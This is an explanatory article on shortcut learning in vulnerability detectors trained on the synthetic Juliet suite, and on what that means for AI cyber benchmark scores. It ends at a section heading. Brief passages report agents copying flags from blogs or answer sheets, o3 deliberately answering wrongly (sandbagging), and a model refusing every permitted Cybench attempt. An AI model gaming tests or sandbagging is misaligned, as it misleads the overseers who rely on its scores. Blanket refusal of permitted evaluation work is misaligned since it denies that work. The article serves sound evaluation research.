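# What Shortcut Learning in Vulnerability Detectors Says About AI Cyber Benchmark Scores

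## Synthetic test suites, learned detectors and tests of cyber skill

A vulnerability detector is a program that examines source code and reports security flaws. Some machine-learning detectors have scored above 95% on test programs containing deliberate flaws, but they did so by recognising traces of how people had produced the code. AI companies and government institutes now publish scores for the cyber attack and defence skills of far more capable models, and the question is whether the detectors' record gives evaluators a reason to distrust those scores too.

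### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and CWE numbers

A few lines of C are enough to show the kind of flaw at stake:

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[20];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function reserves 20 bytes of memory, called a buffer, and uses `strcpy` to copy a name into it. `strcpy` copies until the name ends, even if the name is too long for the buffer. An example in MITRE's *CWE-120* has a name of 24 characters. C adds a zero byte to the end of every string, so the copy needs 25 bytes, and the last five overwrite the memory after the buffer.

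A running function keeps its local data in a region of memory called the stack, which also holds the return address, the place where the computer resumes work once the function has finished. Data written past the end of the buffer can overwrite this address. Junk bytes usually crash the program, but an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can insert the address of their own code, which the program then runs with its full privileges, as MITRE's *CWE-121* explains. A one-line check that the name fits before it is copied fixes the flaw.

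The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of the types of mistake that lead to security problems. CWE-121 is the stack-based buffer overflow described above. It falls under a broader entry, CWE-787, which covers any write outside the bounds of a buffer. Researchers often call each entry a "class" of weakness.

The list describes its entries as weaknesses. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. A vulnerability is a property of a system that somebody could trigger or exploit to cause a security failure. Nobody can exploit `greet` if every part of the program that calls it first cuts names down to 19 characters, or if no input ever reaches it. So the lines above show a weakness for certain, but whether they create a vulnerability depends on code that isn't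 shown. Any test that requires a verdict on a single function, without the rest of the program, has this problem.

### Why NIST collected flawed programs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public collection of flawed programs called the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD). In April 2024 it held more than 450,000 programs in five programming languages, covering more than 150 classes of weakness (Black, 2025, *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*). Most are synthetic and a page or two long. One generated PHP suite contains 248,592 programs, over half of the total. Juliet, a suite that the National Security Agency built from templates and first released in 2011, had grown to about 87,000 programs in C, C++ and Java by version 1.2. The collection has only a little over 170 full-sized production programs, plus 7,770 variants of real applications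 with bugs that people inserted.

A NIST group started the collection in 2005 to find out what software assurance tools could and could not catch. In practice, these have mostly been static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Such a tool typically models how data moves through a program, then searches for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where it can do harm. In `greet`, it would follow `name` from the user's input to the `strcpy` call, find no length check on the way and raise a warning. NIST's *SARD Acknowledgments and Test Suites Descriptions* lists a 2013 study that compared nine tools on two SARD suites.

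A static analyser's rules are set before the test, and it learns nothing from the suite. If every flawed program in a suite had a longer file name than its repaired version, the analyser's warnings would be the same. A vendor could tune the rules to a public suite, but would have to do so deliberately. Artificial code is therefore a tolerable test for these tools. It may be too easy, or unlike what programmers write, but the analyser does not learn to use its quirks to identify flawed programs.

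A good suite also needs programs without the flaw, because otherwise a tool that warns about everything would get a perfect score. Many SARD cases come with a corrected version for this reason. One early suite from MIT Lincoln Laboratory has 291 basic programs, each in four versions. One version stays inside the buffer, and the other three write outside it by a small, moderate and large distance respectively.

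Black wants test suites to have realistic code, fully known bugs, and many varied cases. No existing source has all three. Open-source software is realistic and plentiful, but nobody knows all the bugs in it. Code with publicly reported vulnerabilities is realistic and has known bugs, but there is too little of it and it lacks variety. Synthetic suites have many known bugs, but Black calls their code "far from what is usually written and used". NIST has tried to solve this problem by inserting bugs into real programs, with mixed results. In one large government effort, the inserted snippets were unrelated to what the host program was doing and did not resemble programmers' mistakes.

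Training a detector takes thousands of examples with reliable labels, which are scarce because expert labelling of real code is slow and open to dispute. Synthetic suites provide both the volume and the labels. SARD's records give the type and location of almost every flaw in a machine-readable format, and the corrected versions of the flawed code supply matching "safe" examples. Black grants that it is tempting to train on Juliet but warns that anyone who does should take "the greatest care", since function names and repeated templates can reveal the label.

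### How a learned detector gets its score

The researcher starts with code samples, usually single functions, each labelled vulnerable or safe, and splits them at random, with perhaps four fifths for training and the rest for testing. The model converts each training sample into numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. The labels don't include the reason a sample is vulnerable. The researcher then runs the trained detector on the held-out test set and counts every score above some threshold, often 0.5, as "vulnerable".

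All the usual measures come from one table of counts. Here is an invented test of 1,000 functions, of which 100 have a flaw:

| | Detector answers "vulnerable" | Detector answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Function has the flaw | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Function is safe | 40 (false positives) | 860 (true negatives) |

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%.
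- Precision is the share of warnings that are right: 80 / (80 + 40) = 67%.
- Recall is the share of flawed functions that the detector catches: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 73%.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A detector that always answered "safe" would score 90% on this test and find nothing. F1 is stricter here, but it can also mislead. On a test where half the functions are flawed, a detector with no skill can get an F1 of 67% by always answering "vulnerable", since its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, pairs F1 with the false positive rate for detection tasks. That rate is the share of safe functions that are flagged as vulnerable, which is 40 out of 900 in the table. Reporting it helps because a detector that always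 answers "vulnerable" has a false positive rate of 100%.

The random split also helps expose a model that has merely memorised individual training samples, since it would do badly on new ones. But the training and test samples come from the same dataset, so they share any quirks that run through it.

### Shortcut learning

Suppose someone trains a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, so the model can get most of the labels right from the background alone. It then fails on a landbird standing in front of a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such failures, uses this example to define shortcuts. Some features of the input are relevant to the task its designer intended, in this case the features of the bird. A correlation between any other feature and the label is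 spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

Waterbirds spend their time near water, so the link between background and label also exists outside the dataset. If one photographer had taken all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label perfectly, but only because of how the dataset was put together. Synthetic code is very prone to this problem. A person or a script produced the flawed and corrected programs by some procedure, and anything the procedure did differently for the two becomes a cue, a feature that predicts the right answer without being the flaw.

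Training checks only the label, so it doesn't favour the relevant features over the cue when both lead to the right label. According to the survey, models tend to use whatever is easier to learn, and to use the cue when the relevant features are noisier than it is. In code, the cue can be much easier to learn. To recognise the overflow in `greet`, a model has to connect the size of a buffer with the length of a string that arrives from somewhere else, whereas it can detect a telltale word in a function's name without analysing the rest of the code. A random split will not reveal that a model relies on the word, because the held-out programs contain it too. The detector scores 95% or more on them and may be close to useless on code from another source.

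Models that can recall published text and use tools can also get a right answer without the skill under test, either by remembering it from their training data or by coming across it during the test. Whether either is possible depends heavily on the type of test.

### Four ways to test an AI model's cyber skill

The easiest test to run is a set of knowledge questions. The model answers with a letter or a short text, which is scored against an answer key, though some benchmarks have a second model grade free-text replies. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which tests knowledge at the level of professional certificates, uses multiple choice because it is easy to measure and scale. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find such tests useful for tracking a model during development but doubt that they reflect an attacker's higher-order competence.

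A related but more demanding kind of test requires the model to search for its answers. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave AI agents the logs of a simulated company that had suffered two attacks and asked them 31 questions from a public competition for defenders. The best model earned 93.9% of the points. The researchers also asked models the questions without giving them any tools, and some still recovered a substantial number of the answers. The competition data dates from 2017, and the researchers treat this result as a warning about contamination, meaning that answers may have been in the training data.

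Judging code is the task closest to what the learned detectors did. The model receives a function or a longer stretch of code and classifies it as vulnerable or safe, sometimes adding the CWE number. An answer is correct if it matches the label, and the results go into the same table of counts as before. A paired test is stricter because the model earns credit only if it flags the vulnerable function and also clears the fixed version, so answering "vulnerable" every time earns nothing.

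In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets a target, such as a small website or an encrypted file, and a command line to work with. The task's author has hidden a secret string, the flag, so that exploiting a weakness in the target reveals it. The model passes by submitting the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, has 39 such tasks from four hacking competitions, in fields that include cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). As Kassianik and colleagues describe the scoring, a program looks for the flag in the model's answer, ignoring capitalization. The model may submit up to three times per attempt, and the score is the average over three separate attempts at each task.

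The format is popular because a machine can check the outcome, as *LLM agents security duality* points out. A flag is also too long and arbitrary to guess, unlike a choice between "vulnerable" and "safe". But the check covers only the submitted string, so an agent that found the flag in a published solution would get the same point as one that broke the encryption. *Cybench* (2024), the paper that introduced the set, gives a partial view of how an agent reached the flag by using subtasks. These are intermediate questions with their own checkable answers, such as which file contains the account credentials.

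Scores on these tasks are now high. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench in the July 2026 comparison by Kassianik and colleagues. Claude Fable 5 scored zero in the same comparison because it refused all 117 attempts before making any tool calls. Its score therefore doesn't measure its ability, and it shows that scores can be misleadingly low as well as misleadingly high.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues for cyber ranges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* because capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. A range is a simulated network in which experts have placed vulnerabilities so that each successful step makes the next one possible. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two ranges,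 one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system and the other, The Last Ones, with a 32-step attack on a company network. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

On a cyber range, a model runs commands instead of writing an answer. In The Last Ones, it has to find vulnerable machines, steal passwords and move between parts of a network to take data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range's 32 steps form nine milestones, and the score rises as the model reaches them, so a run can partly succeed. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps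 on average.

The ranges of that period were easier than a well-run company network. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI would not say whether a model that beat them could beat a well-defended system. Like the synthetic suites, they contained weaknesses that their builders had planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a newer, harder range in which the builders did not deliberately plant a route, so a model that gets through has found one they did not plan.

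## When a detector's failure is evidence about another system's score

Learned detectors scored above 95% on synthetic suites by picking up traces of how people had made the code. This alone is not a good reason to think that GPT-5.5, which solved 94.1% of Cybench, lacks the skill too, because the same reasoning would count against any high score on any test. To draw a conclusion from the comparison, we have to identify exactly what went wrong with the detectors' scores and then check whether the same thing can go wrong with the newer ones.

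### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. They cannot measure a personality trait directly, so they write a questionnaire and then have to show that the answers reflect the trait. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a test needs evidence of construct validity whenever people read it as a measure of a quality they cannot measure directly. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures.

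The tasks in a cyber benchmark are only a stand-in for cyber skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered at least some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers nevertheless tend to report results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some developers are more careful. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, lists construct validity among the limits of its own cyber tests.

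*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps in drawing a practical conclusion from a score. An evaluator first infers a capability from the score, then infers from that capability what the system would do in the real world. The detectors' scores misled people at the first step. A detector that could truly find overflows in one-page programs but failed on large ones would mislead them at the second.

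A system may do worse on a new test because it relied on a shortcut or because the new test is harder. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school hacking competition in 2025 and solved nothing in a professional one. The professional contest was much harder, which is enough to explain the drop. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding vulnerabilities, cites work in which detection accuracy was 10.5% higher on synthetic datasets such as Juliet than on real-world ones. Cues in the synthetic code could explain the gap, but so could the greater difficulty of real code. To show that a system relied on a cue, researchers have to remove the cue without changing the rest of the task.

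### Five conditions for the warning to transfer

The conditions here, and the formula after them, are this reference's own analysis. The detectors' failure is a warning about another system's score if all five of these hold:

1. The test contains a cue.
2. The system can use the cue, because it trained on it, remembers it or can find it during the test.
3. The scoring gives credit for answers that the system obtained through the cue.
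4. The system would not have solved those tasks anyway.
5. The cue is missing in the setting that people use the score to describe.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a case from animal psychology that meets all of these conditions. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to understand questions, but he was reading the answers from small changes in the questioner's face. People accepted a right answer no matter how he got it. He had no other way to get one, and he failed when he could not see the questioner.

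The warning applies only when every condition holds. A static analyser with fixed rules, for example, does not use a cue. A model cannot have memorised a suite that nobody has published, which is one reason Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to hold some tasks back.

Scoring rules vary widely in what they accept as a pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Capture-the-flag scoring is stricter, but it accepts copied flags, and Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found a flag on a blog. If an evaluator reads the record of each run and disallows such passes, they earn no credit and the third condition no longer holds.

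A model may copy a published answer because that is quicker, even though it could have worked the answer out. The pass is then no evidence of whether the model has the skill, but the score is no higher than it would have been without the shortcut. So a high rate of shortcut use does not by itself show that a score is badly inflated.

The fifth condition depends on what someone wants to conclude. Criminals can search the web too, so it would be odd to deduct points from a model that looks up a published attack on an old piece of software and runs it. The same method will work on any company that has not updated that software. But a model that looks up the flag for an exercise has gained nothing it could use on a real target. The detectors' shortcut was also useless outside the test suite, where programmers do not label their functions as flawed.

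### How much a shortcut can add

Let *c* be the share of tasks that a system can solve properly. Of the remaining tasks, let *q* be the share that it passes through a cue. The measured score *P* is then

P = c + (1 − c)q

and the inflation is the second term, (1 − c)q. Here are two models with the same q of 0.30:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves properly | 0.30 | 0.90 |
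| Passes only through a cue | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 |
| Measured score | 0.51 | 0.93 |

The same tendency to take shortcuts inflates the weaker model's score by 21 percentage points and the stronger model's by 3, because the stronger model has fewer tasks left where a shortcut could change the result. A detector that relies only on the cue is the extreme case, with c near zero and q near 0.95, so its score is almost entirely inflation.

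A high score is not necessarily safe. A score of 0.93 also results from c = 0.30 and q = 0.90, and an evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone. The evaluator needs a separate estimate of q to calculate c = (P − q) / (1 − q).

An evaluator can't get q directly from a test's records. Suppose a model scores 0.93 and an audit finds that it used a shortcut in 30% of its passes. Then c is 0.93 if the model could have solved all of those tasks properly, and 0.65 if it could have solved none of them. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to block the shortcut and run those tasks again.

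The type of test also limits how large q can get. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of flawed and safe functions, a coin toss passes half the tasks on average, and luck enters the formula in the same way as a shortcut. Hacking tasks that require a flag can't be passed by guessing. Code-judging tests therefore start from a worse position than hacking tasks, even before anyone looks for cues in either.

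### Whether general models are in the detectors' position

The best reason to resist the comparison is that the detectors were trained and tested on the same suite. A general language model learns from all kinds of text, and its developers don't normally train it on one part of a suite and then test it on the rest. A pattern in the code that correlates with a label doesn't help a model that hasn't learned the correlation, unless the pattern is obvious, like a function name containing the word "bad".

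Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested part of this in *Sifting the Noise*. They gave three general models only the names of programs from the OWASP Benchmark, a synthetic suite of 2,740 small Java web programs, about half of them vulnerable, and asked for each program's label. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. The researchers then asked an agent built on one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, to pick out the false alarms among static-analysis warnings about real C and C++ projects. The agent reached an F1 of 95.5%, even though the vulnerabilities dated from 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. With only 50 warnings, the exact figure is imprecise, but a system that relied on remembered answers should have done far worse.

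Many cyber tests also require a working attack, which the detectors' tests do not. A suspicious name can be enough to answer a yes-or-no question, but in a capture-the-flag task it could at most help the model decide where to look, and the model would still have to write a working exploit. Only cues that supply the flag, or most of the steps to reach it, can replace that skill. This seems to me the strongest of the objections.

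Published solutions could be such a cue, but two tests of whether models recall them found no evidence that they do. *AICrypto* (2025) compared models' success on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online and 65 without. Models did no better on the 85, and tended to do worse. This is reassuring, but organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, which would hide some of the benefit of recalling them.

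In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested seven general-purpose models for memorised code. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions from PrimeVul, a public set of real vulnerabilities, and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 commit messages. No model reproduced any of the functions or messages, even approximately. But this is a demanding test of memorisation, because a model could have learned that a function was once vulnerable without being able to reproduce its code. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and later ones may memorise more.

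The same researchers measured how much leaked answers raise a model's score when it does learn them. They trained a small code model on three vulnerability datasets and mixed some of the test questions, with their labels, into the training data. Leaking 20% of the test raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. There are many opportunities for leakage, since NIST has been publishing flawed programs for two decades and hackers routinely post their solutions after a competition. *OpenAnt* warns that a public dataset can both be in a model's training data and contain structural cues. So there is good evidence that leakage inflates scores when it happens, but rather little on how often it happens to the large models.

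An agent with web access can look up answers instead of remembering them. Xiong and Zhang turned off browsing where they could so that agents couldn't fetch the benchmark's answer sheet. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) concludes that such shortcuts have inflated benchmark scores on offensive tasks. The objection about training therefore rules out only one of the three ways a system can come to use a cue. Memory remains possible and poorly measured, and agents can also search, which the detectors could not do.

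### Scores that are too low

The problems described so far push scores up. Bengio and colleagues point out that cyber benchmarks can also understate what a model can do, when evaluators fail to elicit its capabilities. Elicitation means giving a model the instructions, tools, time and attempts it needs to show its ability. Outside groups have reportedly built better software around some models and drawn out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had shown.

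The effect can be very large. On the 50 warnings about recent C and C++ code, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms when it could move through the project's files and work in several steps, but 36.4% with a single plain prompt. Someone who had seen only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability to identify false alarms.

Evaluators also usually cap how many tokens a model may use, where tokens are the small chunks of text it reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving when they reached it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A score measured under a lower cap therefore partly reflects the cap.

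Kirgis and colleagues add more mundane causes of low scores. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. Refusals also lower scores, as when Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer questions wrongly because it would be penalized for doing too well.

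*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the common advice to treat a model's score on a public benchmark as an upper bound on its ability, since the model may have seen the answers. This is sound if the evaluator gave the model everything it needed, but otherwise the model's real ability may be higher than its score.

Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the decision. A company that relies on a model to check its code will miss flaws if the score was too high. A score that was too low is the greater concern for a government institute judging whether a model could help criminals break into networks.

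The two errors can also offset each other. Suppose a model could properly solve 60% of the tasks, but a tight budget lets it finish only 42%. If it passes 30% of the remaining tasks by relying on a cue, that adds 17 points, for a score of 0.59. An evaluator who removes the shortcut passes will report 0.42, which is much further from the model's true ability of 0.60.

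## The Juliet suite: code patterns that give away the label

The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote Juliet to test static analysers, and it wanted the results to be easy to check. When an analyser raises a warning about ordinary software, a person often can't determine in a reasonable time whether the warning is right. The NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012) gives this as one reason for using artificial programs, whose flaws are known in advance. The code itself contains labels for these flaws, so a learned detector can train on the labels.

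### Building a test case

The agency generated most of the C and C++ cases with a program it calls the Test Case Template Engine. The program places a flaw in a series of standard pieces of surrounding code, called flow variants. Variant 01 is the flaw on its own. Variant 03 puts it inside `if(5==5)`, a condition that always holds, and variant 54 passes the data through five functions in five separate files. Version 1.2 has 1,617 types of flaw and 61,387 C and C++ cases, so each type appears about 38 times on average, with different surrounding code.

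Here is one of the simplest cases, *CWE122 Heap Based Buffer Overflow CWE131 loop 01*, with the code and the names shortened:

```c
#ifndef OMITBAD
void CWE122_loop_01_bad() {
    int source[10] = {0};
    /* FLAW: Allocate memory without using sizeof(int) */
    int *data = malloc(10);
    for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) data[i] = source[i];
}
#endif

#ifndef OMITGOOD
static void goodG2B() {
    int source[10] = {0};
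    /* FIX: Allocate memory using sizeof(int) */
    int *data = malloc(10 * sizeof(int));
    for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) data[i] = source[i];
}
void CWE122_loop_01_good() {
    goodG2B();
}
#endif
```

`malloc(10)` reserves ten bytes on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. The loop then copies ten integers into that space. On most computers these take 40 bytes, so the last 30 bytes land outside the buffer. The fixed version runs the same loop but reserves enough room for all ten integers with `malloc(10 * sizeof(int))`.

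The other differences have nothing to do with memory. The comments read FLAW and FIX, and the function names contain "bad" and "good". The names are used for scoring. A warning of the right type counts as a hit inside a "bad" function and as a false alarm inside a "good" one. The lines that start with `#` are compiler directives. Defining `OMITBAD` leaves the flawed function out of the program, and defining `OMITGOOD` leaves out the safe ones.

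Two further differences are easier to miss. The fixed function is `static`, so code in other files can't call it. Thousands of cases reuse the name `goodG2B`, and without `static` those names would collide when someone compiles the whole suite together. The safe half also has an extra function that does nothing except call each fixed version in turn, since a case can have several. The flawed half doesn't need one because it has only one starting point.

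### Two patterns that survived the cleaning

In *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, Germano, Vieira and colleagues (2025) measured how far such traces can mislead a detector. They used the compiler directives in the C and C++ part of Juliet 1.3, the latest version, to split each case into a flawed file and a fixed one, which gave them 64,099 of each across 116 CWE types. They deleted the comments and replaced names containing hints such as "good", "bad" or "cwe" with neutral ones such as `FUN0` and `VAR1`.

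Earlier researchers had mostly stopped there. Germano and colleagues compared the cleaned files side by side and found that two patterns still separated them:

| Pattern | Safe files | Flawed files |
|---|---|---|
| A `static void` function | 99.7% | 8.3% |
| A function that only calls other renamed functions | 99.6% | 0.01% |

Both follow from the NSA's design rules. Some flawed files also have `static` functions, because the rules call for them in certain helper code.

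A script could exploit this without machine learning and without checking the size of a buffer. One that labeled a file "safe" whenever it found the calling pattern, and "vulnerable" otherwise, would be right on 99.8% of the files. One that looked only for `static void` would be right on 95.7%.

Germano and colleagues list seven earlier studies that trained detectors on SARD code, some of which reported F1 scores between 96% and 98.6%. Six had neutralised names, but none had dealt with these two patterns. That makes the old scores suspect but doesn't prove them wrong. Germano and colleagues did not rerun any of the studies, and several had given their models program slices (only the lines that bear on a particular risky operation), which may well have left out the calling function.

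### Training with and without the patterns

For their own experiment, they adapted CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of source code, to classify code as vulnerable or safe. CodeBERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer files into overlapping chunks.

The researchers trained one version of the model on files that still had both patterns and another on files without them. Names and comments did not reveal the label in either set, so the first version stands in for the earlier studies. Each model was trained on 80% of its own set, then tested on the remaining 20% and on all of the other set.

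| Training files | Test files | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With patterns | With patterns | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| With patterns | Without patterns | 63.0% | 54.7% | 99.6% | 70.6% |
| Without patterns | Without patterns | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Without patterns | With patterns | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The model that trained with the patterns lost almost 37 points of accuracy on files without them. Harder flaws can't explain the drop, since both sets contain the same flaws. The drop occurred even though most of the test files were cleaned copies of files that the model had trained on.

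The model's 99.6% recall has the same cause as its poor precision. Both patterns mark safe code, and no matching pattern marks flawed code, so the model had learned to label code safe if it contained such a pattern and vulnerable otherwise. Once the researchers removed the patterns, it flagged most of the code as vulnerable.

### Checking the figures

The four figures in that row don't fit the test that the paper describes, in which exactly half of the files are vulnerable. Let *v* be the vulnerable share of the items that the researchers scored:

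- With a recall of 0.996, the model catches 0.996*v* of all items and misses 0.004*v*.
- With a precision of 0.547, its false alarms are 0.996*v* × (0.453 / 0.547) = 0.825*v*.
- Its errors therefore add up to 0.829*v*. An accuracy of 63.0% means that errors are 37% of all items, so *v* = 0.37 / 0.829 = 0.446.

So only about 45% of the scored items were vulnerable, and 55.4% were safe. False alarms made up 36.8% of all items, which means the model flagged about two thirds of the safe code. If the test had been balanced, the same precision and recall would imply 58.6% accuracy and false alarms on 82% of the safe code.

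The chunks are a likely explanation. When a long flawed file is split into several chunks, perhaps only one contains the flaw, and the rest may count as safe. The paper doesn't give the chunk counts needed to confirm this. The collapse is clear with either figure, but the false alarm rate affects how to interpret it. A model that relied only on the two patterns would have flagged all of the safe code once they were gone, but this one still labeled about a third of it safe. It must have learned something else that separates safe files from flawed ones, which could be some knowledge of the flaws or other traces of the template engine.

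### Did the other model learn to find flaws?

Germano and colleagues conclude that the model trained without the patterns "effectively learned to detect vulnerabilities". They cite its accuracy of 98.5% on held-out files without the patterns and 98.6% on files with them. The 98.6% adds very little because that test set included other versions of the files the model had trained on, so their conclusion depends on the 98.5%.

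Those files were not very new to the model either. If an average flaw appears 38 times and the researchers split the files at random, about 30 of its versions go into training and 8 into the test. On the catalogue page for NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*, neighbouring cases have the same description except for the flow variant. A test file may differ from a training file only by an `if(5==5)` around the same lines. Replacing distinctive names with `FUN0` and `VAR0` can only make the files more alike. In describing SARD, Black repeats a warning that Juliet's variations may give only "the illusion of diversity".

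Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, extracted 253,002 functions from Juliet and found that only 16.3% were unique. They trained a detector based on CodeBERT on Juliet and three other datasets, and its performance fell by as much as 82% when they removed duplicates. Germano and colleagues kept all 128,198 files in their data, though the overlap there may be smaller because whole files probably repeat less than single functions do.

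In a well-cleaned pair, the flaw may be the only difference left. A model that distinguishes `malloc(10)` from `malloc(10 * sizeof(int))` has then used the right line of code. But it could have compared the space reserved with the space needed, which would also work on code it has never seen, or it could have memorised from thirty near-copies which line goes with "vulnerable" and which with "safe". Testing on a random split can't show which method it used.

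The variable names may give away the label in the example that Germano and colleagues print to illustrate the model's understanding. The example is a stack overflow. Both versions declare a 50-character buffer, `VAR0`, and a 100-character buffer, `VAR1`, and copy a 99-character string. The flawed version points `data` at `VAR0`, the safe one points it at `VAR1`, and the rest of the code is identical. The researchers could see no pattern here other than the flaw. But before the cleaning, these buffers were called `dataBadBuffer` and `dataGoodBuffer`, and a related case in *juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy of the suite prepared for machine learning, declares them in the same order. If the renaming follows that order throughout, `VAR0` always replaces `dataBadBuffer` in this family of cases, and a model could get the label from the digit without comparing any sizes. Researchers could test whether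 a model does this by swapping the two names, which would leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and checking whether the model's answers change.

The way Juliet fixes its flaws also leaves a trace. In thousands of cases, the safe version just replaces the dangerous input with a fixed value, which Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*, counts as the suite's most widespread problem. One flawed program reads a number from the user and adds 1, which overflows if the number is already the largest that fits. One of its fixes checks the number first, as a programmer would, and the other sets the number to 2. Cases under nineteen CWE entries use the fixed string "foo" in the same way. These programs are safe, so a model that has learned to look for "foo" is right for a partly sound reason, but it would be of little use on real patches, which seldom discard the user's input. Deleting comments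 and renaming functions doesn't remove these constants.

Germano and colleagues raise part of this objection. They list as a limitation that the model may have learned hidden clues in the cleaned data, and they recommend testing such models on real code, though they did not do so. *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (2025) describes a dataset of past vulnerabilities in Debian packages, built to make up for Juliet's shortcomings. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) found that detectors trained on one dataset, including Juliet, generally did poorly on others.

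An easier check would use only Juliet. The researchers could put all versions of a flaw on the same side of the split, so that the test contains only flaws that were not in the training data. If accuracy stayed near 98%, their claim would be much stronger. They could also delete the flaw and leave the rest of the code unchanged, as other researchers have done with other detectors, to see whether the model's answer depends on the flaw. Until someone runs checks like these, the 98.5% shows that CodeBERT can sort Juliet files without the two patterns, but it is weak evidence that the model can find flaws outside Juliet.

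### The five conditions applied to Juliet

The model that trained with the patterns meets all five transfer conditions. The test contained a cue, the model had learned it in training, and any answer that matched the label earned credit. When the cue was removed, the model got about two thirds of the safe code wrong, so it would not have solved those items without it. In the formula from the previous section, *c* for safe code is at most about a third, and nearly all the rest of the model's score there was inflation. Its right answers on flawed code don't show that it could detect flaws, since it labeled almost all code flawed unless it found a sign of safety. The fifth condition holds because C programmers use `static` functions in both flawed and safe code.

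For the model trained without the patterns, only the fourth condition is unresolved. The model was trained on Juliet and scored the same way, and constants such as "foo", which real code lacks, remain as possible cues. We don't know how many files it could have judged correctly without them.

Researchers still use Juliet to test newer systems. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a test of language models on pairs of flawed and fixed Juliet functions, all from flow variant 01. In such a test, any names left unchanged would give away the label. *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025), a Juliet-based benchmark for language models, removes the words "good" and "bad", but its reviewers still saw potential for bias because it relies on a single dataset.

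With the words gone, a general model could use the `static` pattern only if it had learned it from Juliet. It may have, since the suite has been public for about fifteen years with labels in the names and comments. Black wrote that the NSA planned to generate a custom suite for each user instead of issuing another fixed version, and expected this to reduce the incentive to tune tools to the test. But if the agency kept the same design rules, the new programs would still contain the pattern, and a model that had learned it from the old suite could use it on the new one.

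## Five detectors tested on code with the flaw removed

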